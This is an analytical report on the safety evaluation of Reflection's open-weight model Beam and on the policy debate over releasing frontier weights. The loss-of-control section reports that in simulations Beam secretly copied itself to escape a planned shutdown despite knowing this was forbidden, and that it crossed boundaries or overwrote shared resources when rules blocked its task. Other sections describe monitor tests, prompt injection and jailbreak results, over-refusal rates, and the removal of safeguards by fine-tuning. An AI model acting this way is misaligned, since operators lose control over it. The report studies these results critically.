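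Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help is too strong for a trial of this size. None of the ten Beam users wrote a good plan, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure how much either helped. Reflection notes that the difference between the models isn't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

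There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. For its own test, Reflection used a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. Beam scored 62.4%. Scores across the models compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 the highest, and guessing would give 25%. This is good evidence that Beam knows less about the subject than the leading Chinese models, but the questions don't test whether it could guide someone through a long practical task.

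### Loss of control

For this category, Reflection asked whether people can follow what Beam does, whether its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use, and whether operators can intervene.

To study the first question, it had another model monitor Beam's written reasoning and measured how often the monitor noticed problems, such as the use of a planted answer. It compared Beam only with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size. Beam was about as easy to monitor as GLM-5.3-Flash on most tasks, and clearly easier when it had copied an answer because an authority supposedly endorsed it. The monitor did badly with both models when they changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user.

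Reflection counted how often Beam remarked that it was in a test. Except in tests that tried to break its safeguards, Beam did this about as often in safety tests as on ordinary prompts. Reflection acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The most revealing results come from simulated jobs in which Beam could weaken a control over itself, although the job did not require it. Reflection ran each of 16 scenarios 20 times. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight in the scenarios built to test those behaviours. Its rate of unauthorised persistence was 0.3, and all of those cases came from one of the three scenarios that tested for it. If Reflection kept a similar number of runs for each scenario, Beam showed this behaviour in about nine out of ten runs of that one.

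In the scenario, Beam learns that it will be permanently shut down before it can finish its work. It starts copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy can finish the job, and it tells nobody. It usually acknowledges beforehand that the rules forbid this. Reflection still rated the risk Limited, partly because Beam's stated aim was to complete the task rather than preserve itself. This is a weak reason, because an operator who has ordered a shutdown has lost control of the copy whatever the motive, and Reflection's own framework lists self-replication and unauthorised persistence among the behaviours that can justify a Critical rating. A better argument for the rating is that Beam behaved this way in a simulation, where it had no real controls to defeat. Some rival models scored zero only because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

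Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, found a similar pattern. In a hacking exercise with a fixed boundary, Beam stayed inside the boundary in all five runs when it could solve the exercise that way, and crossed it in four of five when it couldn't. In another task, Beam could finish only by overwriting a shared resource, and it did so in three of five runs. Each test had only a few runs, but together with the copying scenario, the results suggest that Beam is most likely to break a rule when the rule prevents it from finishing.

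In a more realistic trial now under way, Beam runs a vending business in Reflection's New York cafeteria, where it chooses stock, sets prices and finds suppliers. The evaluation company Andon Labs caps Beam's spending and requires human approval for bank transfers. Reflection hadn't reported results from this trial when it gave Beam its Limited rating.

### Cyber offence

Reflection tested Beam's hacking ability on 50 private challenges from Irregular, a security-testing company. In each, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, using up to 1,000 commands and no human help. The two best models solved 31. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges but failed the single expert one. Beam beat every other Western open model and trailed the leading open models. Reflection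 describes Beam as reliable on routine attacks, although most rival models solved nearly all the easy challenges.

In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across types of individual task, and it completed none of the long scenarios that resemble a real intrusion. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and didn't materially change the threat. Beam's failure on the long scenarios is the best support for the Limited rating. However, the software that ran Beam in Reflection's tests wasn't tuned for hacking, and Reflection expects that better software would raise the scores.

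### How Beam answers harmful and harmless requests

Iris Safety Evaluations (ISE), Reflection's in-house test suite, covers 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, self-harm and weapons. Its main part has 100 human-written conversations for each kind, 60 with a single request and 40 with several. About half are adversarial, meaning the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. A judge model classifies each response.

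| Type of request | Beam's success rate | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 87.7% | 123 |
| Sensitive but permissible | 70.8% | 292 |
| **All harmless** | **81.5%** | **185** |
| Harmful, with unclear intent or a harmless pretext | 83.4% | 166 |
| Clearly harmful | 94.7% | 53 |
| **All harmful** | **88.9%** | **111** |

Success means refusing or redirecting a harmful request, and answering a harmless one or asking for clarification. Reflection counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, so the 111 failures include vague or partial answers that might do no damage.

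Beam handles harmful requests safely more often overall than any other open model in the comparison, and none does better on harmful and harmless requests combined. Its success rate on harmful requests ranges from a low of 83.3% for biological weapons to a high of 96.0% for sexual content. The average over turns also understates the risk from a persistent user. If failures were independent, someone making three harmful requests would get past the safeguards at least once about 30% of the time.

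Reflection used ISE throughout Beam's safety training and scored the reinforcement learning in a similar way, so Beam had an advantage over its rivals on this test. The judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 91.5% of responses, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

Over-refusal seems to be limited to sensitive subjects. On 100,000 ordinary user prompts, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, similar to the rates for other open models. Over-refusal would mainly affect people such as security researchers and doctors, who have legitimate reasons to ask questions that resemble harmful ones.

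Beam loses its lead when the models use tools. Reflection had an automated user start with a legitimate task and then push an agent towards a harmful goal for up to 15 turns. Beam went along in 14.5% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 47.0%, Kimi K3 in 7.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 4.4%. The test didn't cover weapons or hacking.

### What persistent attackers found

Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal. The tests covered biology, chemistry, hacking, propaganda and general harmful content. Reflection reports 50 scenarios each for biology and chemistry, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 for each.

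Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any area. In biology and chemistry, Gray Swan found a successful attack in fewer than half of the scenarios, but in the other areas, a persistent search could find one in most scenarios. These results better indicate Beam's resistance to a determined attacker than ISE does, because such an attacker needs only one success.

The same difference appears with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. In Reflection's own tests, a fixed attack worked on Beam about 3% of the time, and almost never after Reflection added a short warning to the agent's instructions. Gray Swan's attacker could adapt, and it found a working attack in most scenarios.

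Gray Swan and Irregular worked for Reflection, which summarised their findings in its own report. Handshake and Mercor, two companies that also supplied ISE conversations, contributed 1,500 hours of human attacks. Reflection lists no outside tests by a government body. The closest is a public prompt injection competition that Gray Swan built in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart.

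### Copies with the safeguards removed

Reflection tested Beam in its trained form, with hostile instructions added, and in compressed versions. The compressed versions refused harmful requests about as often as the original. Reflection's safety chapter describes no test of a copy that had been trained to stop refusing. Anyone with enough hardware can try to make such a copy, starting from Reflection's training recipes. Irregular limited its conclusion to the form of the model it tested.

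Some results are still informative about altered copies. The question sets on virology and pathogens mainly measure knowledge, and Beam almost never refused the DNA tasks. A copy without safeguards would probably keep those abilities, and further training could add to them. The ISE scores, the biology refusal test and most of Gray Swan's results depend on Beam refusing requests, so they provide little assurance that such a copy would be safe.

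The trial with novices is harder to interpret, because Reflection doesn't report how often Beam refused. If refusals kept the novices' scores near zero, a copy altered to stop refusing might have helped them considerably more. Reflection could find out by removing the refusals from both Beam and Kimi K3 and repeating the trial with more people. Beam might well keep its Limited rating, since several rivals know about as much about pathogens and refuse less often. The rating would then depend on how dangerous the other available models already are, and very little on Beam's safety training.

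## The dispute over releasing frontier weights

Reflection based Beam's Limited rating on a comparison with other open-weight models, which presupposes that developers may release such models. Whether they should be allowed to became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Reflection signed it, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts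 235 signatories and credits Microsoft with organising them.

### The case for release

Reflection's safety argument is that outsiders who hold the weights can find faults the developer missed and fix them without asking permission. There is good evidence that outsiders find faults. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Thinking Machines notes that researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Fixing faults is harder because, although anyone can publish a corrected copy, existing users don't have to install it.

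Inspectors also need more than the weights. The research institute Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well, arguing that outsiders need them to reproduce results and check a developer's claims. Without Beam's training data, researchers can study how the model behaves but will struggle to trace a fault to the text that caused it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection promises to release its in-house safety tests, which would at least let others rerun the tests behind its main scores.

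The argument about power has support well beyond Reflection. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may pursue. The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral on open weights but grants much of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he says people who own their AI are like free farmers and people who rent it are like serfs. But he adds that someone with an open model can use it but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory could.

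Control is the easiest benefit to verify. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," Laskin told Constantin. A bank that has downloaded Beam can keep running it even if Reflection changes its prices or disappears. The July letter's signatories make the same point about dependence on one supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts it.

Nobody has measured the economic gain from releasing weights well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of open-weight AI itself and relied on evidence from related fields, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. Such evidence makes a benefit likely but is little help in estimating its size.

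### What a developer gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update had made it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for every user of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year, because downloaded copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing it. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

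The developer also can't see what people do with those copies or cut off an abuser. Closed models usually run behind filters that check requests and answers, but anyone running a model on their own machine can switch such filters off. Further training can also stop the model itself from refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make this take more effort.

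A company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. Reflection wants banks and governments to customise Beam, so its tools for checking guardrails after fine-tuning address a real problem, provided customers use them. Licence terms offer less protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. Beam's Apache licence does not forbid military use.

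There is firm evidence that image generators are misused. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence for text models is weaker. Researchers have found variants trained specifically for malicious tasks, but the existence of a variant doesn't show how many attacks it made possible or what the attackers would have used instead.

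Both sides accept that nobody can take back a release, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Amodei, in Anthropic's reply, thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more, and his best example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's argument is much stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and patch it. Even then, the patch protects only organisations that install it in time. Anthropic competes with open models, so it has money at stake, as Nvidia does.

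### Testing a copy without safeguards

Since others can remove a model's refusals, a developer must remove them first to learn what an abuser could do with the model. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology, with tasks related to creating threats and access to a web browser, and in hacking, with security puzzles. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

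Those results are out of date because open models have improved enormously since, but the method is still the right one. Thinking Machines used a version of it before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. It trained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models gave. This test was milder than OpenAI's, which also taught the model new skills, and Thinking Machines' post gives no scores. Reflection's published safety chapter doesn't describe either kind of test.

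Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which filtering the pretraining text greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats, and restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a model's refusals. One filter needed less than 1% of the model's training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had done little for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better on whole scientific fields than on narrow topics or on a model's general willingness to help. It may never work well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

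### Marginal risk and the problem of many small steps

Beam's rating is based on marginal risk, which is a sound standard for a single release decision. If criminals can already download a model that is just as useful to them, withholding Beam would not hinder them but would deprive lawful users of a tool. Thinking Machines used the same reasoning for Inkling.

A developer with the most capable model can't use this defence, because no equivalent model exists, and that is a strength of the standard. Its weakness is that developers have to show only that the added risk isn't "material", and each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

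If each developer compares its model only with those already available, the total risk can grow several times over without anyone deciding whether that is acceptable. Suppose current models create a 1% chance of a serious attack each year, and developers treat an increase of up to a tenth as immaterial. One release raises the chance to 1.1%, a change no test could detect. The next developer compares its model with that one and raises the chance by another tenth. After ten such releases the chance is 1% × 1.1^10, or about 2.6%, and after twenty it is about 6.7%, even though every developer has followed the rule.

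One reply is that this describes only models that move the frontier. A model that adds nothing leaves the total unchanged, however many others like it appear, and Beam's mediocre hacking results suggest that it adds little to hacking ability. But the tests can't distinguish no increase from a small one, as Reflection's trial with 20 novices showed, so some of the releases that look harmless will add a little.

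Another reply, from Thinking Machines, is that a model too risky to release today may become safe to release once organisations have patched their systems. Better defences could offset some of the increase in the example, particularly in hacking. The argument is much less reassuring for biology if Amodei is right about how long defences take.

A developer can also argue that holding back its own model would achieve nothing, because competitors will release theirs anyway. This is often true, and it's the best argument for Beam. But every competitor can make the same argument, so it supports common rules for all developers better than it supports letting each one decide.

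The obvious fix is to compare risk with its level on a fixed date as well as with the latest rival model. In the example, capping the total rise in risk at a quarter of its starting level would allow two releases and block the third. The comparison should also include how easy a model is to use. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling, being accessible and customisable, could give more people access to existing dangerous capabilities even if it had no new ones. The same question applies to Beam, which comes with compressed versions and recipes for further training. Reflection says it considers "relevant societal factors" but doesn't explain how they affected the rating.

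### Would Beam displace Chinese models?

Reflection argues that without a strong Western option, the world will build on Chinese models. Whether Beam changes that depends on what its users would otherwise have chosen. An agency that can't use Chinese software would have rented a closed American model or gone without, so Beam gives it another option without reducing the use of Chinese models. To reduce that use, Beam would have to win over the cost-conscious American companies that Marshall describes. FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, so these companies are unlikely to switch in large numbers because of quality.

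The available adoption figures are only suggestive. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b show that an American open model can find a large audience, but not whether those users gave up another model, or which one. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If users still switch that readily, Reflection can attract them quickly with a better model, but it can also lose them just as quickly.

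The US government could settle the matter with a ban. In its July post, Anthropic mentioned reports that officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a commentator said in August that limits on using Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" from the government's rules for testing new ones. A ban would probably help Reflection in the United States more than any improvement to Beam, but it would not apply to buyers elsewhere.

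Displacing Chinese open models would also do little for safety, because criminals could keep using Kimi K3 however many banks chose Beam. Amodei argues similarly that a ban would bind legitimate American companies but not bad actors. His main worry about China is military, and he considers open weights irrelevant to it because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the army. He would instead restrict chip exports and industrial-scale distillation. The good reason to want a Western open model is therefore that lawful users would depend less on Chinese suppliers.

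### Staged release, thresholds and waiting

Several proposals fall between releasing weights immediately and never releasing them. Thinking Machines would first let a small group use a model through an interface, then open that interface to the public while monitoring it, and publish the weights only if the evidence at each stage supports doing so. Defenders would get access early enough to patch their systems. The company could also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers, giving them much of the benefit of open weights while keeping the ability to watch for abuse and revoke access. But Reflection's customers want to escape the provider's power to revoke access.

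Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show that the risks are manageable. Above some level of danger, the weights would stay private. They note that one company can now publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A shared threshold would fix that, but it requires an agreed way to measure danger, and Thinking Machines concedes it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

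Alexander would wait until after the first serious attack to campaign for a ban. He expects AI-assisted crime to grow gradually enough that governments will react then, and he thinks an earlier campaign would fail. He also puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives some warning of what is coming; Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. But a ban after the first attack can't withdraw the model that made it possible, and Alexander concedes that AI might progress so fast that the first attack is already a very large one.

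### What the law requires, and what it may require next

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, partially exempts open-weight developers. They don't have to supply most of the technical documentation required for closed models, but they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. These duties took effect in August 2025. Özcan and colleagues explain that a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, acknowledges that developers can't monitor open models after release and puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release.

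Beam's pretraining used about a third of that compute. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the limit, and Reflection used roughly 7 million chip-hours for it. If those chips averaged about 12% of the peak speed that Reflection assumes, Beam exceeded the limit. Pretraining averaged 18%, but reinforcement learning involves generating text, which typically uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Beam may therefore be above or below the limit, and a larger successor would very probably exceed it.

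The United States relies on developers to cooperate with testing. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, they may give the government up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before they share it with partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the resulting framework covered only closed models and explicitly excluded released open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House hasn't released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public can't check whether it now includes them.

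Beam is too far from the frontier for this to matter much, but it would matter for the frontier models Reflection wants to build. A 30-day review would be nearly three times as long as Beam's eleven days of early access. That is a modest delay for a company that trains models for months, and the review would come at the only point when it could still prevent harm.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would also place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If that duty extended to copies of open-weight models that other people have altered, Reflection could face liability for products it cannot see or change.

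Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing evaluators inside frontier laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. The proposed wait would mainly slow the companies ahead of Reflection and could help it catch up. Mandatory testing would be a greater burden on Reflection, particularly if regulators required results from copies without safeguards.

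In the July letter, Reflection and the other signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, which matters to Reflection because it used other developers' open models to prepare its training text. They do call for rigorous evaluation. But waiting for demonstrated harm suits products that a company can withdraw, and the signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.
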